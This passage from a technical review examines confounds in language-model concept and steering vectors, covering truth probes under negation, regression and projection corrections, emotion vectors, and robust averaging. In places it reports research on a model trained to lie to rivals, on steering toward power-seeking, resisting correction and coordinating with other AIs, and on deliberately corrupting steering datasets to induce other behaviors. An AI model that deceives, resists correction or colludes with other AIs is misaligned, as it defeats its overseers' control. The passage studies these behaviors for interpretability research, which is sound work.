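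Later work shows that the size of this confound varies with the model and its training. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The classifiers did better than chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that a classifier trained on simple statements ranked negated ones backwards in two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, but the ranking was correct after those models were fine-tuned.

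The effect of negation also varies between layers of a single model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found almost perfectly reversed rankings of negated statements in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but good rankings by the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 9%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two directions explained about the same amount. A researcher working with one layer of one model can't assume that affirmative statements are enough, and including negated ones takes little extra work.

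Balancing does not always improve a direction. *The Geometry of Truth* also tested whether adding a mean-difference direction makes a model treat false statements as true, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is complete success. In LLaMA-2-13B, including negated city statements in the data used to compute the direction raised the score from 0.77 to 0.85. But combining "x is larger than y" with "x is smaller than y" statements lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.26. In LLaMA-2-70B, the same combination made almost no difference.

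The directions that separate true from false statements may explain this. For the two kinds of statements, these directions are opposite in the 13B model but the same in the 70B model. Averaging opposite directions cancels most of both, and the small remainder may be mostly noise or some other shared difference.

### A truthful answer and the expected answer

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained a model to report a secret value of 0 or 1 truthfully when an ally asked and falsely when a rival asked. The true value and the answer the task calls for are always opposite with rivals but always the same with allies, so examples with allies alone can't show which of the two a classifier has learned.

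In Gemma-2-9B, a classifier trained on ally cases to recognize the true value had an AUC of 0.006 on rival cases. One trained on both kinds reached 1.000. The mixed set was about twice as large, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so part of the gain could come from the extra training data. But doubling the ally cases would not have added any examples in which the two answers differ.

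A confounded set does not always produce a confounded result either. Two other models had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the true value, and their ally-only classifiers still scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival cases.

### Swapping the answer letters

Multiple-choice prompts are easy to counterbalance because the researcher decides which option comes first. Assigning the letters purely at random over 250 questions typically leaves about 6% of the letter effect in the average, by the 1/√n rule. Using every question twice, once in each order, removes the rest.

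Swapping the letters leaves the wording of the options unchanged. One corrigibility question that Panickssery and colleagues used asks whether the model consents to speaking in more slang. The options are "Yes, I consent to this change" and "No, I don't consent to this change". The corrigible option begins with "Yes" and is one word shorter, whichever letter it has. Both prompts in the pair contain both options, but the activation at the final letter can reflect the content of the option the letter selects. If most questions are worded this way, the vector may represent agreement as well as corrigibility.

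Balancing "Yes" and "No" requires some questions whose corrigible answer is "No", such as "Do you object to this change?" Even with equal numbers of each answer, the gap between "Yes" and "No" may not average exactly to zero, as the balanced datasets of Tan and colleagues suggest.

### Properties that nobody balanced

Balancing works only for confounds that someone thought to measure. Using both affirmative and negated city statements balances association, but in both kinds the true statement is also the one most people believe. *The Geometry of Truth* acknowledges that its simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish truth from common belief. Doing so would take statements that are true but widely doubted. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, the reply to a similar question was that the general truth direction might still be a combination of other features, although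 it had worked on new topics and kinds of statement.

Random assignment would also balance unmeasured properties on average, but researchers can't always use it. They can randomize which letter marks an answer, for example, but not whether *actress* is a female word.

Balancing one property can unbalance another. The pairs added to remove the length gap include *gentleman*/*lady* and *husband*/*wife*, in which the female word is usually more common. If the original list had been balanced on frequency, adding these pairs would make its female words more common on average than its male words. Suppose length contributes 0.3 to b and frequency contributes 0.1 at right angles to it, so b has magnitude 0.32. If removing the length gap raises the frequency contribution to 0.4, the total confound grows from 0.32 to 0.4.

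Psycholinguists have the same difficulty choosing words for experiments. Anne Cutler described it in a 1981 paper, *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance*, and asked in the subtitle whether the field would be able to run any experiments at all in 1990. Each newly discovered influence on how people process words adds a property to control, so fewer words meet all the requirements.

Matching on five unrelated properties leaves only about 16 of 500 pairs if each property rules out half of the candidates. With V = 25, the random error of those 16 pairs is 1.6, several times the error of the full confounded list. Weighting wastes less data because it only requires the five mean gaps to be zero. If ḡ²/s² is 1/3 for each property and the gaps are uncorrelated, the 500 weighted pairs are equivalent to about 188 equally weighted pairs.

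### A nonsignificant difference is not a match

Researchers often use a significance test to support a claim of matching, reporting for instance that two sets of words "did not differ in frequency (p > 0.05)". Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, examined articles from a neurolinguistics journal. Of the 86 that reported such known properties of their materials or participants, 58 tested them for significance, and 47 of those treated a nonsignificant result as proof of a match.

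The test is unsuitable because it checks for a difference between the wider populations that the words came from, while only the words used in the experiment can distort the experiment's result. The confound adds ḡ·c to an averaged direction, where ḡ is the mean gap of the list itself, so no inference about other words is needed.

The test result also depends on the number of pairs. Suppose 20 pairs have a mean gap of 0.3 in log frequency with a standard deviation of 1. The p-value is about 0.2, so the list would pass as matched, but the average still contains 0.3·c. With 1,000 pairs and the same standard deviation, a mean gap of 0.07 would be significant, although it adds less than a quarter as much to the average.

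Sassenhagen and Alday recommend matching as closely as is practical, reporting the size of the remaining differences, and including the confounds in the statistical analysis. For a set of pairs, the most useful numbers to report are the mean and standard deviation of the gap. These also determine how much weighting would reduce the effective number of pairs.

### Concepts without opposite pairs

Some concepts have almost no pairs with the opposite gap. All twelve comparatives from BATS are longer than their adjectives, by 1.8 letters on average. The pair *little* and *less* has a gap of −2, so adding it could balance the list, but only if it received 47% of the total weight. The thirteen pairs would then count for only about as much as four equally weighted pairs. The length gap would average to zero, but the average would strongly reflect the quirks of *less*, which is also a word for quantities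 and for subtraction. Nouns formed with *-ment* have no pair with the opposite gap.

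## Correcting the averaged direction afterwards

When a list can't be balanced, or a researcher notices a confound only after computing the direction, the remaining option is to correct the average. Difference vectors from one source identify only the sum w + b, so the correction needs other information, such as measured gaps, a known nuisance direction or activations from other texts.

### Regression on the gaps

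Regression takes the difference vector and the measured gap of every pair. It fits

d_i = w + β·g_i + e_i

by least squares in each dimension and keeps the intercept as the estimate of w. The intercept is the predicted difference vector for a pair with a gap of zero, and the slope β estimates c, the confound's effect per unit. With s for the standard deviation of the gaps, the estimates are

β̂ = Σ_i (g_i − ḡ)·d_i / (n·s²)  and  ŵ = d̄ − ḡ·β̂

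In words, regression estimates the confound's contribution ḡ·c and subtracts it from the average. Substituting the model into these formulas gives the error:

ŵ − w = ē − ḡ·Σ_i (g_i − ḡ)·e_i / (n·s²)

The first term is the usual random error, with an expected squared length of V/n. (V now counts only the variance that the gaps do not explain.) The second term comes from the error in the slope, and its expected squared length is ḡ²·V/(n·s²). The two terms are uncorrelated because the deviations g_i − ḡ sum to zero, so their expected squared lengths add:

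E‖ŵ − w‖² = (V/n)·(1 + ḡ²/s²)

The ratio ḡ/s is the distance from the mean gap to zero, measured in standard deviations. The farther zero lies from the gaps in the list, the more the regression has to extrapolate and the larger the error.

The table shows this for 1,000 pairs with V = 25, a mean gap of 0.3 and a confound of length 0.5. Without correction, the expected squared error is 0.275.

| Standard deviation of the gaps | Variance multiplied by | Squared error after regression |
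|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 37 | 0.93 |
| 0 | – | no estimate |

With a standard deviation of 0.1, regression hardly improves on the plain average, and with 0.05 it is much worse. It reduces the total error only if the number of pairs n exceeds V·ḡ²/(s²·‖b‖²), which is 100 for a standard deviation of 0.3 and 900 for 0.1. Above that number, additional pairs keep reducing the error, because the corrected average approaches w instead of w + b.

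If the gap is the same in every pair, w cannot be recovered, because each difference vector is w + 0.3·c + e_i and every way of splitting w + 0.3·c into two parts fits the data equally well. The length gap of the nouns in *-ment* is an example.

Errors in the measured gaps also leave part of the confound uncorrected. A researcher who counts words in Wikipedia instead of the model's training data will get each frequency gap slightly wrong, and random errors flatten the fitted slope. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the measurement errors 0.15, the slope shrinks to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.0225), or 80% of its correct value. A fifth of b then stays in the intercept, however many pairs the list has. The intercept also includes any confound unrelated to the measured gap, and it can be wrong if the confound's effect is not linear.

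### Deleting a known direction

Projection, the method that removed the planted topic from a steering vector, doesn't require gaps. It subtracts the component of the averaged direction along a vector u of length one that stands for the confound:

d̄ − u(u·d̄)

But u·d̄ includes any part of the concept that lies along u, and projection deletes that part too.

Suppose w is (1, 0) and the confound points along u = (0.6, 0.8), which has a cosine of 0.6 with w. A confound of length 0.5 adds (0.3, 0.4), so the average is (1.3, 0.4), about 17 degrees from w. The average's component along u is 1.1, of which 0.5 comes from the confound and 0.6 from w. Removing the whole component leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is about 37 degrees from w, more than twice the error before the correction.

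Let w, the concept direction, have length 1, and let κ be the cosine between u and w. If κ is positive and the confound points the same way as u, deleting u brings the average closer to w only if the confound is longer than κ/(1 − 2κ²). This threshold is about 0.22 times the length of w for κ = 0.2 and 2.1 times for κ = 0.6. If κ is above 0.71, deletion never helps. Regression avoids this problem because it subtracts only the confound's estimated contribution, here 0.5·u.

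Brain researchers have the same difficulty. *Variational Representational Similarity Analysis (vRSA) for M/EEG* (2025) corrects estimated brain responses by multiplying them by a matrix R that removes every pattern the confounds could have produced. The corrected estimate is RU plus noise, where U stands for the true responses, so R also removes any part of them that resembles a confound.

*RASteer* (2026) erases concepts from image generators while trying to preserve others. Its steering direction often overlaps with the directions of the concepts it should preserve, and deleting the shared part in full would weaken the erasure. As a compromise, the method removes most of the shared part when the overlap is small and a smaller fraction when it is large. This limits the weakening but leaves some of the unwanted component in place.

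Removing several nuisance directions one after another can bring back part of the first if they are not perpendicular. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) converts them into perpendicular directions that span the same space, then removes them all. It repeats this in each layer because a direction can change between layers.

A more aggressive method repeats the deletion until no linear classifier can detect the unwanted property. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, warns that this can substantially damage unrelated features when concept vectors are correlated, because each round removes another direction that may contain part of a useful feature.

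Even a successful deletion may not remove the behavior. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) examined steering vectors that induced an untargeted behavior along with the intended one. The researchers deleted the untargeted behavior's direction from the vector at every layer, which left the vector exactly perpendicular to that direction, but it still induced both behaviors. The deleted direction may have been an imperfect estimate, or later parts of the model may link the two behaviors. If they are linked, the side effect would remain even if the vector were exactly w.

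### Removing the main variation in neutral text

Often nobody knows which direction to delete, but candidates can be taken from ordinary text. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, where they computed vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. Each vector was the mean activation for one emotion's stories minus the mean over all emotions.

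The shared topics balanced one confound, but the vectors still sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. The researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which these activations vary most. They took enough components to explain half of the variance and removed them from every emotion vector.

The reasoning is that a direction along which neutral text varies a lot is unlikely to be mainly about emotion. Researchers don't have to identify the confounds, but the method misses those that vary little in neutral text. For example, if the stories about fear mostly took place at night, the fear vector would partly represent darkness. The method might not remove that part, because neutral conversations may hardly vary in whether they involve darkness.

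Sofroniew and colleagues report that the cleaning smoothed some token-to-token fluctuations and that their qualitative findings also held with the raw vectors. They add that the cleaned vectors probably still contain some confounds from the stories.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, compared raw and cleaned vectors in two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They computed vectors for eight emotions from labeled texts, then cleaned them by removing the main component of 12,810 neutral texts. They also computed a valence direction by subtracting the average of the four negative emotion vectors from the average of the four positive ones.

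| Measure | 0.5B raw | 0.5B cleaned | 3B raw | 3B cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for recognizing emotions in new texts | 0.616 | 0.883 | 0.611 | 0.891 |
| Cosine of valence with a sentiment direction from tweets | 0.076 | 0.717 | 0.166 | 0.664 |
| Effect of steering with valence on tweet sentiment | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.276 | 1.214 |
| Accuracy of tweet classifiers using the emotion scores | 88.7% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 90.1% |

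The steering effect is the shift in the log odds of answering "positive" rather than "negative" at the highest strength tested. The strongest of 50 random directions produced shifts of 0.187 and 0.590, so the raw valence direction shifted the log odds less than some random directions did, and the cleaned one shifted them about twice as much.

The correction did not help the classifiers, probably because they could already cancel a shared nuisance component by weighting the eight emotion scores each one received. Someone who uses a single vector for reading or steering can't do this.

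These large gains came from deleting one direction. At the layers used for the later tests, the first component accounted for more than 99% of the variance in neutral text. When activations vary so much along one direction, even a chance difference between two groups of texts will lie mostly along it. The deleted part may therefore have included random error as well as a systematic confound. Khan and colleagues' comparison can't separate the two, but repeating it with more texts could, because only the random part would shrink.

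Cleaning had a much smaller effect in a larger model. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure of Sofroniew and colleagues in Gemma 2 27B with 205,200 new stories. Cleaning removed 18% of the variance among the raw vectors. The correlation between the vectors' main axis and human ratings of pleasantness rose from 0.681 to 0.720, and the correlation between the second axis and ratings of arousal (how calm or excited an emotion is) rose from 0.619 to 0.668. Both correlations use only 45 emotions, so these increases are small compared with the uncertainty.

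Hollowell also built emotion vectors from the model's input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Cleaning these emotion vectors raised the correlation for pleasantness from 0.378 to 0.479 but lowered the correlation for arousal from 0.282 to 0.179. The drop could be chance, but overcorrection could also cause it if neutral texts vary in how excited they sound.

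Some unwanted responses remained. Hollowell ran the cleaned vectors over 25 million tokens of other text and found the token to which each responded most strongly. For 90 of the 171 vectors (53%), that token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Random directions peaked on such tokens more often, about 66% of the time. The surrounding passages usually fit the emotion, so the vectors are better at finding emotional passages than at locating the emotion within them.

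### Contrastive covariance steering

Contrastive covariance steering, the method that *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* proposes, uses other concepts to decide what to remove. It takes example texts for the target concept and for several others, labeled only by concept. The computation has four steps:

1. Average the mean activations of all the concepts, and subtract this overall mean from every activation. Call a centered activation h, and the centered mean of the target concept δ_t.
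2. For each concept c, average the matrices h·hᵀ over its examples to get its scatter matrix S_c. For any direction u of length one, uᵀS_c·u is the mean squared activation along u.
3. Compute A_t = S_t − r·S̄, where S̄ is the average scatter matrix of the other concepts and r is a weight the researcher chooses.
4. Find the k eigenvectors of A_t with the largest eigenvalues and project δ_t onto the space they span.

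With these eigenvectors as the columns of W, the steering vector is W·Wᵀ·δ_t. They are the solution to a maximization problem:

maximize tr(Wᵀ·A_t·W) subject to Wᵀ·W = I

The trace sums the target's mean squared activations along the k directions and subtracts r times the average of the same sum for the other concepts. The method therefore keeps directions along which the target's examples lie far from the overall mean and the other concepts' examples usually don't.

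As an example with invented numbers and r = 1, suppose the mean square along the true concept direction is 1.0 for the target and 0.2 for the others, a difference of +0.8. Along a topic direction, it is 0.9 for the target, because its examples mostly share one topic, and 1.1 for the others, because theirs cover many topics. The difference is −0.2, so the method would tend to drop the topic. But if the other concepts' examples hardly varied in topic, their mean square might be 0.1. The topic would then score +0.8, the same as the concept, and the method would keep it.

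On the dataset with the planted topic imbalance, this correction used no topic labels and raised the steering score from 0.306 to 0.543, close to the 0.583 from deleting the known topic direction. The vector's cosine with the topic direction fell from 0.849 to 0.071, so the topic's share of the squared length fell from 72% to 0.5%.

Projection's advantage on the full AxBench benchmark is harder to attribute to confounds. It raised scores by 0.17 to 0.19 points, on a scale from 0 to 2, for vectors that already used the overall mean, and by 0.28 to 0.36 points for plain differences of means. Some of this gain may come from removing random error. The researchers also chose k and r separately for each concept by measuring how well steering worked. With k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept, scores were 0.14 to 0.19 points lower.

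The choice of other concepts also matters. In a test on 20 target concepts, with k fixed at 16 and r chosen separately for each, five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit. The average score was 0.811 with ten and 0.814 with twenty, but it declined with fifty. A larger pool is more likely to include concepts similar to the target. Their examples also lie far out along w, so subtracting their scatter can remove part of the target concept, as projection does when u and w overlap.

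### Filtering with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, many of which people can interpret. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one to filter activations before averaging them. They computed each feature's mean strength in the positive and negative examples, kept the k features with the largest absolute difference, and set the others to zero. They then rebuilt every activation from the remaining features and took the difference between the positive and negative means.

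This rule can remove idiosyncratic confounds, because a feature that varies at random has a small mean difference. It keeps systematic confounds, because their mean difference is large. If the positive answers are consistently longer, for example, a feature for long answers is among the first it keeps. The rebuilt activations also include the part of the original that the autoencoder could not reproduce, so any confound in that part remains.

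Zhao and colleagues tested six behaviors in Llama-3.1-8B with 50 prompts each. They measured success as the increase in the share of answers showing the behavior. Using the best of four values of k for each behavior, filtering beat the plain difference of means on five of the six. It raised success from 16% to 26% for sycophancy but lowered it from 34% to 32% for refusal.

Choosing the best k after seeing the results favors the filter. With the same k for every behavior, the average success rate was between 19.0% and 23.3%, compared with 19.7% without filtering. One answer out of 50 equals two percentage points, so these differences are small. A researcher could instead read the descriptions of the selected features and discard those unrelated to the concept. That could remove a systematic confound, but only if the autoencoder represents it separately and the researcher recognizes it.

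### Rescaling with the causal inner product

The causal inner product changes how much the confound counts without removing it from the vector. It measures squared length after dividing by the variance of the vocabulary in each direction. Suppose w and b lie along two separate axes of that variation, with ‖w‖² = 1 and ‖b‖² = 0.25 under the ordinary dot product. Call the variances along these axes σ_w² and σ_b². The confound's share of the squared length is then

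(0.25/σ_b²) / (1/σ_w² + 0.25/σ_b²)

| Variance along b compared with w | Confound's share | Angle between the average and w |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | 27° |
| Four times as large | 6% | 14° |
| A quarter as large | 50% | 45° |

Rescaling makes a confound look smaller if the vocabulary varies a lot along it, as may be true of word frequency, and larger if the vocabulary varies little. The confound's share would fall to zero only if the variance along it were infinite.

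The choice of measure has practical effects when Park and colleagues multiply an averaged direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ to get the steering vector Cov(γ)⁻¹w + Cov(γ)⁻¹b. Relative to the push along the concept, this makes the push along the confound a quarter as large in the second row of the table and four times as large in the third.

The shares also depend partly on convention. Park and colleagues' theorem leaves one free scaling factor for each of d concept directions in a d-dimensional space. They set all the factors to one and say they have no principle for choosing unique values. If w and b lie along two of these directions, other permitted values could give the confound any share between 0 and 100%.

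The causal inner product is more useful in combination with projection. Ordinary projection went wrong in the example with w = (1, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8) because the two directions were not perpendicular. Under an inner product that makes them perpendicular, one can delete

u·⟨u, d̄⟩_C / ⟨u, u⟩_C

from the average w + 0.5·u. The inner product of u with w is zero, so this removes exactly 0.5·u and leaves w. The researcher still has to know u, and the concept and the confound have to be perpendicular under the estimated inner product, which Park and colleagues found to be only approximately true of most concepts that can vary independently. If u is itself an average over imperfect pairs and contains some of w, deleting it will remove part of the concept again.

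### Robust averaging

Robust averages use only the difference vectors or activations themselves and give less weight to those far from the rest. They can help when a few pairs are badly wrong, but they can't remove a shift that all the pairs share, because such a shift doesn't make any one pair stand out.

Suppose 20 of 100 pairs have a confound of 2.5 and the other 80 have none. The mean confound is 0.5, but the median, a simple robust average, is zero. If all 100 pairs have a confound of 0.5 instead, the mean and the median are both 0.5. If 60 pairs have a confound of 1 and 40 have none, the mean is 0.6 and the median is 1. In this last case, robust averaging treats the clean pairs as outliers and gives a worse estimate than the mean.

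Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, corrupted up to 40% of the data used to compute steering vectors. They tested six behaviors, such as power-seeking, on three models with three to seven billion parameters. Each dataset had 800 pairs for computing the vector and 200 for testing it. They compared the ordinary mean with several robust estimators. The best was the Lee–Valiant estimator, which uses the ordinary mean to find a central region and reduces the weight of points outside it according to their distance.

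Scattered corruption, in which the researchers replaced examples with strings of random characters, shortened the steering vector but barely changed its direction. The Lee–Valiant estimate matched the vector from clean data until about 30% of the examples were corrupted.

Swapping the positive and negative examples in some pairs had a stronger effect on length. A swapped pair contributes −(w + b) on average, so if a share p of the pairs is swapped, the mean is

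(1 − 2p)·(w + b)

At 20% the vector keeps 60% of its length, and at 40% it keeps only 20%, but its expected direction does not change. In the experiments, steering became noticeably weaker above 20%. The robust estimator restored most of the lost strength except at 40%, but a researcher who adjusts the vector's length would hardly need it.

Coordinated corruption did change the direction. Here the researchers replaced some pairs with pairs for a different behavior, all of which pull the average the same way. Up to about 10–20% corruption, the intended behavior changed little, but beyond that the vector could also induce the other behavior. How well the robust estimator worked depended on the relation between the two behaviors:

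- **Opposed behaviors.** The vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for resisting correction had a cosine of −0.67. The estimator removed most of the effect of the corruption on both behaviors.
- **Similar behaviors.** The vectors for wealth-seeking and power-seeking had a cosine of 0.77. When power-seeking pairs contaminated the wealth-seeking data, the estimator moved the vector even closer to power-seeking than the plain mean did, because it gave less weight to the correct examples.

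Most of the other robust methods gave almost the same result as the plain mean, and some found no outliers. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the activations do not have the bell-shaped distribution these methods assume, and that there are more dimensions than examples. Such outliers are hard to see in the running example, where V = 25 and an ordinary difference vector lies about 5 units from the mean. A further shift of 2.5 at right angles to this random variation raises the distance only to √(25 + 6.25), or about 5.6.

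They also tried taking the robust mean of the differences within pairs, instead of subtracting one group's robust mean from the other's. The two methods give the same result with a plain mean but can differ with a robust one, and the version based on pairs usually removed less of the corruption.

With 8,068 training examples instead of 800, the results varied less from run to run, but corruption still affected steering and the Lee–Valiant estimator still removed only part of its effect. The target in all of these tests was the average of the uncorrupted pairs, which includes any confound those pairs share, so an estimator that recovered it perfectly would return w + b.
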